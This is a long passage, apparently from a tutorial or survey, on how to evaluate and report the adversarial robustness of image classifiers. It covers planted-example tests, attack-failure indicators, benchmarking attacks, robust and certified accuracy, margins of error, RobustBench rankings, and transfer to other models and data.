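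Real results can show the same reversal. One defence in Croce and Hein's comparison, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the picture alter which outputs are kept, so the gradient is almost useless. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The best white-box attack in AutoAttack reduced this to 32.34%, and the black-box Square Attack to 20.44%.

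However, accuracy does not always collapse when there is a reversal. Square Attack also beat all three white-box attacks on eight of the nine MNIST classifiers, by 0.6 to 5.6 points, and seven of those eight stayed above 87% accuracy. A reversal shows that a stronger white-box attack is possible, but not how far that attack would reduce accuracy.

### Planting an adversarial example

The comparisons above can reveal a bad attack only if it leaves a visible sign. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a more direct test: change the classifier so that it certainly has an adversarial example, and see whether the attack finds it. For an ordinary network, the test works like this:

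1. Take a test image and make many slightly altered copies. Some lie well inside the budget and others exactly at its edge.
2. Run all the copies through the defended network, but stop before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two labels, "inside" and "edge". It must separate the two groups perfectly and give the original image the label "inside". If it can't, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image.

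Every copy at the edge is now an adversarial example within the budget. The rest of the network is unchanged, so anything in it that obstructs the attack is still there. Zimmermann and colleagues also match the range of the new scores to that of the old ones, because very large scores can block an attack. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and they set the pass mark at 0.95.

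Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences whose original evaluations were all too weak, and eleven of the evaluations failed. One scored 0.04, meaning the attack missed a planted example 96% of the time, because a programming error let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After they corrected the error and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the evaluation scored perfectly, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

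Defences with detectors need two tests. In the first, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector can still pass this test by chance, so the second test requires it to find an example that the detector rejects. One evaluation scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

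The two evaluations that wrongly passed show what the test can miss. In one, the tester had set the attack to move away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one. When the classifier had already mislabeled an image, the attack sometimes changed the label to the correct one. The planted classifier always labels the original image correctly, so the test could not reveal this mistake. In the other, the test was so easy that random guessing found a planted example more than 75% of the time.

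Testers can make the test harder or easier, for example by planting fewer or more examples. This is a weakness because they could keep making it easier until their attack passed. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest version and always comparing the attack with random guessing, since an attack that does little better than guessing has not passed.

All thirteen evaluations were weak, so the eleven failures don't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation. The stronger attacks that later broke these defences give some idea of that rate. Nine passed the test and four failed, though Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that those four attacks could be stronger still.

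### Finding out why an attack failed

A low score on the planted-example test doesn't identify the fault. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, wrote software that watches a gradient attack as it runs and raises an alarm for any of six problems:

- The gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it.
- The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, when the picture moves very slightly at random.
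- The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later picture that doesn't fool the classifier.
- The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps.
- The altered picture fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the change.

The third problem is a software error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. They also repaired the attacks on seven defences and remeasured robust accuracy. The table includes Auto-PGD, which needs no manual repair, and gives the better result from its two losses.

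| Defence | Main problem with the original attack | Original attack | Auto-PGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Scores too large, so gradients are zero | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable gradients | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random changes to the input | Random gradients | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Varied group of networks | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector | Very small gradients | 77% | 3% | 1% |
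| JPEG compression | Attack made for an undefended copy | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Extra "reject" label | Search trapped in the "reject" label | 75% | 2% | 3% |

These figures come from only 100 images per model, so differences of one or two points mean little. The automated attack Auto-PGD was enough for four of the defences, but it overestimated accuracy by 12 to 50 points for k-winners-take-all, JPEG compression and random input changes. The full AutoAttack would probably have narrowed some of these gaps, since it also includes Square Attack.

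Pintor and colleagues then tested six robust classifiers from recent papers with the same two versions of Auto-PGD. With no limit on how much the attack could change an image, both versions failed on at least two of ten images for every classifier, so Pintor and colleagues call the evaluations unreliable. The published accuracies may still be roughly right, because a search may work well near the original image and fail farther away. An attack that passes the method's checks may also be too weak. They compare the method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't prove that there are none.

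Testers often plot the loss during an attack, but the shape of the curve can mislead them. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran 20-step PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One network was adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, and another with 0.2. Their average loss curves looked much alike, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. At a budget of 0.2, however, robust accuracy was 8.35% for one network and 68.24% for the other.

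Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but the comparison mixes two attack budgets. The curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks had similar robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%. A safer conclusion is that a smooth, level curve at one budget is weak evidence of robustness at a larger one. Durgule also tested only one small network design on one image dataset.

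### Choosing among attacks

Even a well-known attack can be weak in a particular implementation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine classifiers. Each implementation could run the model forwards or backwards at most 2,000 times per image. The paper used the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image as the best known result.

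Their score compares whole curves of robust accuracy against budget. Let $\rho$ be the clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the best known result reaches zero accuracy. If $A$ is the area under one attack's curve up to $\varepsilon_0$ and $A^*$ is the area for the best known result, the attack's score is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

An attack that never succeeds scores 0, and one that matches the best known result on every image scores 1. With $\rho = 0.9$, $\varepsilon_0 = 1$, $A^* = 0.3$ and $A = 0.4$, the score is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

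On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all changes, Auto-PGD's original code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version defaulted to five random starts instead of one, so it used up its allowance before it had tried smaller changes. On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each pixel value, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default, while the other version used the DLR loss. A report should therefore name the library, its version, the loss, the number of steps and the number of restarts, as well as the attack.

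Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks with default settings, so a low score may reflect poor defaults rather than a poor attack. They also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. No attack's average score across all the models for a dataset reached 100%, which is a reason to combine several attacks.

Scionis and colleagues took up that idea in 2026 with a program that builds a set of attacks step by step, each time assigning more of a fixed number of model runs where they improve the score most. They chose the sets using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 runs per image, their set matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 when the budget limited the change to each pixel value, on 12 under $\ell_2$, and on all 13 when the budget limited the sum of the changes.

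The gains were often small. With a limit on the change to each pixel value, a common budget, AutoAttack scored more than 98% on all 30 defences, so the choice between the two hardly matters there. Both are scored against the best result from the same pool of attacks, which could miss adversarial examples. All 30 defences used adversarial training, the kind least likely to mask gradients, so a good score on them is little evidence that a fixed set of attacks would work on a new defence built around a detector or a random preprocessing step.

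## Giving the numbers

A robustness test produces one outcome for every combination of image, attack and budget, and the author has to reduce these to a few figures. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist small changes, lists a CIFAR-10 network that labels 87.03% of test images correctly when they are unaltered and 49.25% after AutoAttack at 8/255. The second figure is its robust accuracy. Among the images that the network labels correctly before the attack, 56.6% are still labelled correctly afterwards, so the attack's success rate on those images is 43.4%. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) calculate success rates this way in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. All of these figures are right, but readers can compare them with other results only if the author says what each is a percentage of.

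### What belongs in the main table

A robustness claim needs at least the clean accuracy, the robust accuracy at a stated budget and distance, and the number of test images. Authors usually give the first two. They rarely add the clean accuracy of an ordinary network, so readers can't tell how much the defence lowers clean accuracy.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures this loss of accuracy for 186 defended models from RobustBench, and the result depends heavily on which ordinary model they are compared with. On ImageNet, the defended models were on average 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, 9.5 points less than the median one, and 8.5 points less than one of the same design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average gap was 12.0 points to the best model and 7.6 to one of the same design.

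The same-design comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the defence, but it is rough. Bunzel had to substitute a related design for about half the models. Published baselines differ even for a single design. Bunzel uses 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists one with 94.78%. An author can avoid this problem by training an ordinary copy of the network on the same data and putting its results in the first row of the table.

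### Scoring each image against every attack

If the author ran several attacks, an image should count as correctly labelled only if none of them fooled the classifier. Carlini and colleagues write this as

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X}\; \min_{a \in A} f(a(x))$$

Here $X$ is the set of test inputs, $A$ is the set of attacks and $a(x)$ is the input $x$ after attack $a$. The function $f$ is 1 if the classifier gives the correct label and 0 if it doesn't, so one successful attack makes the minimum 0.

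Suppose a classifier labels ten inputs correctly before any attack:

| Attack | Inputs it fools | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B alone | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| A and B, scored per input | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |

Reporting only the stronger attack would give 60%, as would averaging the two. The correct figure is 40%, because an attacker can use A on the first two inputs and B on the fifth and sixth. Adding an attack that fooled nothing would raise the average to 73%, while the per-input score would stay at 40%.

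Per-input scoring also makes some defences easier to compare. Authors sometimes write that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y, which is not very informative if X is much weaker than Y. Scoring both defences against both attacks gives a single figure for each defence, and these figures can be compared if the threat model is the same.

The set of attacks should include "change nothing", since an attacker can leave an image alone if the classifier already mislabels it. Zimmerli and colleagues show why this matters. For some attacks they had only the altered images, so they estimated the success rate from the drop in accuracy. On attacks where they had both the original and altered images, this method underestimated the success rate by about 3 points on average, because the models correctly labelled some altered images whose originals they had mislabelled.

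AutoAttack scores each image separately, running each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed on. A log in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* entry, a catalogue copy of the project's documentation, shows this for 50 CIFAR-10 images. The classifier got 46 right (92%) before any attack. The first attack fooled it on 19 of these, lowering accuracy to 54%. The second attack ran on the remaining 27 and fooled it on one more, lowering accuracy to 52%. The second attack's "1 out of 27" doesn't measure its strength, because it never ran on the 19 easier images that the first attack had already succeeded on.

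### A curve over budgets

A single budget gives one point on a curve. To draw the whole curve, the author can use attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest successful change that any attack found for image $x$, and there are $n$ images, robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{\text{number of images with } d(x) > \epsilon}{n}$$

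Suppose the smallest change that causes a classifier to mislabel each of five images is 0, 2, 5, 9 and 20 steps out of 255, respectively. The classifier mislabels the first image without any change, so its accuracy is 80% with no attack. Accuracy falls to 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255. Attacks that work at a fixed budget, such as PGD, need a separate run for each budget.

Carlini and colleagues advise continuing the curve until accuracy reaches zero. For an attack with no limit on perturbation size, they recommend reporting the mean or median distance, 5/255 in this example, because the success rate should always be 100%.

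Curves matter for comparisons because they can cross, which changes the ranking of defences. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets, using the $\ell_2$ distance, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as the budget changed. All ten ImageNet defences tested with a limit on the change to each pixel value moved by at least two places. An author who chose the budget after seeing the results could therefore often pick one that favours their own defence.

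A model's rank also depends on the distance used to measure changes. One network trained against changes to each pixel value ranked first of the 20 for that kind of change, but in the bottom half when the limit was on the number of changed pixels, the sum of the changes, or their $\ell_2$ size. These rankings use the area under each curve, which removes the choice of a budget but hides where on the curve a model does well. Scionis and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to also consider which budgets matter for their use. The curve belongs in the report even if the main table has room for only one budget.

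### Models that may refuse to answer

Some defences reject inputs that look suspicious. A classifier that rejected everything would never give a wrong label, so an error rate means little without the rejection rate. These invented results are for one classifier with three settings of its rejection threshold:

| Threshold | Unaltered images: correct / rejected / wrong | Attacked images: correct / rejected / wrong |
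|---|---|---|
| Off | 92% / 0% / 8% | 50% / 0% / 50% |
| Low | 88% / 7% / 5% | 46% / 19% / 35% |
| High | 74% / 24% / 2% | 35% / 50% / 15% |

With the high threshold, an author could report 70% accuracy on the attacked images that the classifier accepted, without mentioning that it rejected half of all the attacked images and nearly a quarter of the ordinary ones. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the results for every threshold as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, so that readers can see how much clean accuracy is lost at each one. Evaluators have to rerun the attack for each threshold, because an attacker who knows the threshold will make images that the classifier only just accepts.

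Whether a rejection counts as a success for the attacker depends on the threat model. A rejection may do little harm if a person reviews the rejected images, but it does more harm if the attacker wants to stop the system from working. Carlini and colleagues add that in some settings a model is allowed to reject adversarial examples but must still classify images that are merely noisy.

### How much a sample can show

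Test images are a sample, so another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. If a classifier gets a share $p$ of $n$ randomly drawn images right, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and 1.0 point for 10,000. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images per model and measured 51.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a public CIFAR-10 network that RobustBench lists at 49.25%. The 1.75-point gap is well within the margin for 1,000 images, so sampling error alone could explain it.

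Comparing two models on the same images requires a different calculation, because only the images that exactly one model classifies correctly help show which is more accurate. Suppose model A scores 0.12 percentage points higher than model B on 5,000 images, a lead of six images. If only A is right on 53 images and only B is right on 47, the difference could easily be due to chance. An author who claims an improvement should report both counts.

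The formula doesn't work when there are no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose none of 1,000 random noise images gets a confident label. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^{1000}$. That chance falls to 5% when $r$ is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. More generally, if $n$ tests produce no failures, the upper limit is about $3/n$.

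None of these intervals covers attacks that nobody tried. The earlier system fails on one input in a billion. If a million random tests of it find no failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is three in a million. That limit is correct, but an attacker who searches for a failing input and finds one can use that input every time.

A confidence interval around robust accuracy treats the attacks as fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a stronger attack would lower the figure. The accuracy of Croce and Hein's classifier fell from 89.48% under one attack to 0% under a second. With 10,000 images, the margin around 89.48% would be only 0.6 points, and more images would have narrowed it without bringing the estimate closer to zero. An author can therefore report "49.25% ± 1.0 under AutoAttack", but can't call that figure the worst-case accuracy.

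### Training seeds and chosen subsets

Training starts from random parameters and takes the images in random order, so the same recipe produces a different network with each random seed. A claim that a training method makes classifiers more robust therefore needs results from several networks, though a claim about one released network needs only that network's results. The margin of error for the test images doesn't include variation between networks.

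Suppose five training runs give robust accuracies of 49.6%, 50.1%, 50.8%, 51.3% and 52.2%. The mean is 50.8%, and the 95% margin of error for the method's average is about 1.3 points. These runs don't show that the method beats a rival at 51.5%, though an author who reported only the best run could claim that it does. A fair report gives either all five figures or the mean, the spread and the number of runs.

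Attacks also have random seeds. An attacker can restart from another random point and keep whichever attempt works, so the author should count an image as correctly classified under attack only if every attempt fails. Averaging over restarts instead would make the classifier look more robust than it is.

Attacks can be slow, so authors often test on a subset of the test set. A random subset is fine if the paper gives its size and lists the images. Other choices can distort the result. If authors keep only the images that the classifier labels correctly, they in effect divide the robust accuracy by the clean accuracy, which is how 49.25% became 56.6% above. Trying several subsets and reporting the best result is no better than reporting only the best training run. If authors drop invalid examples, the paper should give both the original and the corrected figure.

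### What certified accuracy proves

Randomised smoothing is the usual way to certify a label for large networks. It turns an ordinary classifier into a new one, which labels an image by adding random noise to many copies of it, running the original classifier on each copy and returning the most common label.

The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the original classifier would give the winning label to at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, and $p$ is above one half, then no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

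$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote. A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was and the share can't fall far. The formula is the same as the earlier one for the distance to a linear model's nearest error, with $p$ equal to $1-\mu$. This is because a flat border between labels is the worst case. For any other border with the same share, the nearest change that flips the vote is at least as far away.

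Nobody can check all possible noisy copies, so the tester samples them and calculates a lower limit for $p$. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25, on a 0-to-1 scale for pixel values, and 99,000 of 100,000 copies get the label "lion". With a 0.1% chance of error, the lower limit is 98.9% and $R$ is about 0.57. If only 60,000 copies were labelled "lion", $R$ would be about 0.06. The method certifies nothing if the lower limit is 50% or less.

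Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that have the correct label and a large enough $R$. A report should state several things about it:

- **The failure probability.** With a 0.1% chance of error per image, up to about ten wrong certificates in 10,000 would be normal.
- **Which classifier the proof covers.** It covers the voting classifier. A tiny change may still fool the original network. Anyone who uses the voting version with fewer noisy copies may also get a different label by chance.
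- **The distance.** On a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of 8/255 to every value has an $\ell_2$ size of 1.74, so a certificate for 0.57 doesn't cover it. It covers changes of up to about 2.6/255 per value.
- **The number of images.** Running a network 100,000 times per image is slow, so authors often certify only a few hundred. With 500 images, the margin of error can reach 4.4 points.

A certificate applies only to the image it was computed for. Someone with a new image can compute a certificate for it, but without the correct label they can show only that the classifier's prediction is stable. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with cryptography, where proofs don't depend on a particular set of inputs.

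Other methods prove bounds on a network's scores, with no sampling and no failure probability. RobustBench includes one small network certified this way. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two, which leaves only about 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided. But the network's clean accuracy is 44.73%, far below the robust accuracy of the best networks on the same list, though their robust accuracy has only been tested with attacks, not proved.

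Rounding can invalidate a robustness proof, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, whereas subtracting first gives 1. If the exact score for "lion" is only slightly higher than the score for "library", the network may rank "library" first when it runs. Researchers have used such errors to build adversarial examples within a supposedly certified perturbation limit. A sound proof has to allow for rounding on the software and hardware that will run the model, so the report should name both and state the numerical precision.

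### RobustBench and its records

RobustBench makes results comparable by fixing the images, the distance, the budget and the attack. It runs AutoAttack on every entry, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It also keeps lists for $\ell_2$ changes. It notes exceptions, such as entries that used extra training data or a budget of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255.

RobustBench also restricts which defences may enter. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an entry must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time and contain no optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier more robust. The restrictions make a fixed test more reliable, but a defence may be missing from the list only because RobustBench doesn't accept its type.

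A fixed test invites people to build defences that happen to suit it. RobustBench therefore also welcomes results from adaptive attacks and publishes the "best known" robust accuracy, meaning the lowest that anyone has reported to it. In three entries, someone added a new part to a network that was already on the list:

| Added part | Original network, best known | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known |
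|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition seemed to raise robust accuracy. After further attacks, each modified network scored below its original, so the apparent gains probably came from hindering AutoAttack. Bunzel still calls the first MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10, citing 75.28%. Carlini and colleagues insist that if later work lowers a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, every comparison should use 80%.

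As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 list was 73.71%, from a network by Bartoldson and colleagues with 93.68% clean accuracy. Images that people also misread count as failures in the robust figure. The best ImageNet entry in the copy on Ecosyste.ms is MIMIR Swin-L, with 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy. That list may be out of date, since Ecosyste.ms gives 31 March 2025 as the date of the last change to the project's files.

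These are RobustBench's records, and higher figures exist elsewhere. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images, but the copied table doesn't include it. Reznik and colleagues' 62.3% for a Swin-L network would also top that table, but they tested only 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of 3 points. An author has to check that the budget and the test images match before placing an outside figure in the ranking.

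A small difference in rank may mean nothing. The second-place model on the ImageNet list scores 59.56%, 0.12 points behind the leader. The example ImageNet test in RobustBench's documentation uses 5,000 images, and on a sample of that size the gap is six images. The project warns that even clean accuracy on ImageNet can vary slightly with the software version.

A model's rank also doesn't predict how well it handles ordinary disturbances. The documentation gives results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network with zero robust accuracy labelled 74.4% of them correctly. Three robust networks labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly, and the one that did best in fog had the lowest robust accuracy of the three. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which does help on average across the full set of disturbances. An author who cites a rank should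 therefore give the list, its date, the distance and the budget, and claim an advantage only for that test.

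## From the tested inputs to other data and models

The title of Nguyen and colleagues' paper refers to deep neural networks in general, but their main experiments used only two, AlexNet and LeNet. Other researchers had already improved on AlexNet, and Nguyen and colleagues thought the improvements were "unlikely to change" the results, though they had mostly not tested the improved networks. Authors often extend a result in this way to other models, a whole family of methods, new images or other disturbances, and each extension needs its own evidence.

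### To other models

Nguyen and colleagues did run one check on other networks. They trained two ImageNet networks that had the same design and training photographs and differed only in their random starting parameters. They evolved 1,000 patterned images for each network and fed each set to the other network. They repeated this with two digit networks, using 300 images for each. They also swapped images between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a newer design that mislabelled 31.3% of ordinary photographs, about 11 percentage points fewer than AlexNet.

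| Networks | Same label from both | Same label, both above 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two ImageNet networks of one design | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| Two MNIST networks of one design | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| Images made for GoogLeNet, fed to AlexNet | 20.7% | not reported |
| Images made for AlexNet, fed to GoogLeNet | 17.3% | not reported |

With 1,000 labels, random guessing would match 0.1% of the time, so even a 17.3% match rate is good evidence that different designs learn some of the same features. But it's too low to support the claim that an image that fools one network will usually fool another. When two ImageNet networks of the same design agreed on an image's label, the network the image was made for was more confident 96.6% of the time.

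The 6.1% is a share of all the images, including those that never reached 99% confidence on their own network. In the main ImageNet experiment, the median confidence for patterned images was 88.11%, so more than half fell short of 99%. If the same was true here, more than 12% of the images that reached 99% on their own network also reached it on the other. Authors should report this second share too, because readers will probably assume it is the one given.

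A transfer rate also depends on what counts as a transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues took altered digits that fooled a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier, which chose the same wrong digit 54.6% of the time. Among the digits that the linear classifier also got wrong, its answer matched the network's 84.6% of the time, so it must have mislabelled about 65% of all the altered digits. A report could truthfully give 55%, 65% or 85% as the transfer rate, so it has to define the figure. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the models agree because networks trained in the usual way all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, but they accept that this doesn't explain every shared mistake.

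Low transfer is weak evidence that a model is safe. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidences of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and ran the search to maximize that average. After 4,000 generations, it had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 labels. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, so these images fooled all three. Earlier images, made for one network, seldom kept their label on another design because the search had not selected for transfer.

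Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues found that altered digits made for an ordinary network fooled an adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while digits made for the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Attacking the adversarially trained network directly worked slightly less often, at 17.9%. That is a sign that the direct attack was too weak, according to the later checklist of Carlini and colleagues.

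### To a whole family of methods

Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, argued in KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws* that nearly all machine-learning methods share the flaw that newspapers and blogs, reporting the early results, had attributed to deep learning. A linear model that adds up thousands of weighted features will change its answer if someone pushes one feature to an extreme value. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, can go wrong if one answer changes. Fooling images also have a counterpart in text, where software that infers a document's topic can give a jumble of random words the same result as a real document. Lipton conceded that images are somewhat different, because a pixel's value can't go beyond fixed limits.

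These are thought experiments, but Goodfellow and colleagues' measurements support them. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25, their linear classifier mislabelled almost every altered digit. A deep network made fewer errors, but its average confidence in them was 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for the linear classifier. *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* makes the same argument about linear classifiers and adds that the flaw extends to other domains, such as speech recognition.

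One vulnerable linear model is enough to refute the claim that only deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. The claim that all machine learning models are vulnerable needs far more evidence, and RBF networks are a partial exception. The RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a reply to the debate that Lipton's article started, Goodfellow worded the general claim more carefully, writing that the team had found adversarial examples "for every model we have tested". Those models included nearest neighbour, which labels an input by finding the most similar stored examples. The most resistant method so far was a deep network with adversarial training.

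Theory also gives a reason not to blame deep networks in general. Unlike a linear model, a network with at least one hidden layer can in principle give the same answer everywhere close to each training example and still separate the labels. The theorem behind this doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, so the evidence is about deep networks as people usually train them.

Claims about proposed remedies need the same care. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that generative models, which also estimate how likely an input is, might be harder to fool because they could recognise a fooling image as improbable. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one generative model on altered digits, and it mislabelled 97.5% of them. So being generative isn't enough to make a model resist small changes. The test is weak evidence about fooling images, though, because an altered digit still looks much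 like a digit.

Lipton also doubted that attackers would often have the access they need to a model. Goodfellow answered that they can attack a substitute model and rely on transfer. That is possible, but at a transfer rate of 17 to 21% between designs, an attacker who needs a particular label would have to try several images.

### To new pictures of the same kind

People usually take accuracy on a test set as an estimate of accuracy on similar pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by rebuilding two test sets as faithfully as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the original's source collection, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals, and paid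 online workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object.

Every classifier did worse on the new pictures. The losses were 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{original accuracy} - 72.7\%$$

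A classifier with 90% accuracy on the original pictures would get about 79% on the new ones, and one with 95% would get about 88%.

Sampling error can't explain the drop, since the margin of error for 10,000 images is at most about one point. Another possible cause is that researchers tuned their models on the same test images for a decade. If that were the main cause, the newest models should have gained least on the new pictures, but each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with a gain of 1.69 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues therefore think the new pictures were slightly harder, though they can't rule out that tuning contributed about the same amount to every model's drop.

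They also built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. All the photographs had correct labels, and the sets differed only in how readily the workers had picked them as examples of their label.

| How the researchers chose photographs | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
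| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked for each label | 93% | +2.1 points |

The 14-point spread is about as large as the gap between the best and worst tested convolutional networks that were more accurate than AlexNet. The original photographs had an average share of 71%, so the matched set should have been about as hard, but accuracy on it was still almost 12 points lower. Imprecise matching may explain part of this drop. As few as ten workers judged a photograph, so some photographs with a measured share of 70% were probably harder than that figure suggests.

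Claims that one model beats another therefore held up much better on new pictures than individual accuracy figures did. Recht and colleagues also included one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which fell almost exactly on the same line as the others, so its training against small changes gave it no advantage on new pictures. They measured only clean accuracy, however, and an author who claims that a defence works on new pictures has to attack it on new pictures.

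### To noise and other disturbances

The errors that designed changes cause in a classifier are related to the errors that random noise causes. Nicolas Ford and colleagues tested whether a formula that links the two for linear models also works for neural networks, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For most test images it came close. With one CIFAR-10 picture, a network labelled 0.21% of the noisy copies "frog". The formula predicted an error at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.081, and an attack found one at 0.159. With one ImageNet picture, the formula predicted an error at 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any label found another error at 0.024, so the formula gives a rough estimate and doesn't guarantee that smaller changes are safe.

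A related result holds for every classifier. If some noisy copies of a picture cause an error, but fewer than half do, then at least half of the copies are no farther from an error than the distance that the linear formula gives. A failure rate in noise therefore proves that adversarial examples exist close to noisy pictures, but not that they exist close to the clean picture.

Ford and colleagues also tested several ImageNet defences that others had already broken, and none did better on noisy images than an undefended network. The designers could have found the problem by running this test, which takes little compute. A poor result doesn't prove that a defence fails, however, because an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes without doing any better on noisy images.

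Resistance to one disturbance may not extend to another. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped with noise and blur, but on pictures with severely altered contrast the trained network got 55.3% right and an ordinary one got 85.7%. The file format can also matter. Ford and colleagues compared an ImageNet network trained on noisy pictures with an ordinary network of the same design. When they added Gaussian noise to the test pictures in memory, the noise-trained network averaged 67.5% accuracy and the ordinary one 40.3%. On the public version of the same test, which stores the noisy pictures as compressed JPEG files, the figures were 40.3% and 36.6%. Compression reduced the gain from 27 points to less than 4, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. A claim about noise should therefore state the kind of noise, its strength and how the pictures were stored.

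### Old failures and new models

Results about old models can also make new ones look worse than they are. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes this problem in language research. In 2017, Jia and Liang altered passages in a reading test called SQuAD in ways that fooled leading systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on ordinary passages, and 39 and 50 on two altered sets. A 2019 system, XLNet, scored 69 and 77 on those sets, cutting the errors by about half. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

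Research on weaknesses tends to lag behind the models. Bowman sampled ten 2021 conference papers that analysed pretrained language models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Readers of such papers will compare the successes of the newest models with the failures of older ones. This leads them to underestimate the newest models, because developers try to preserve successes and fix failures in each new generation.

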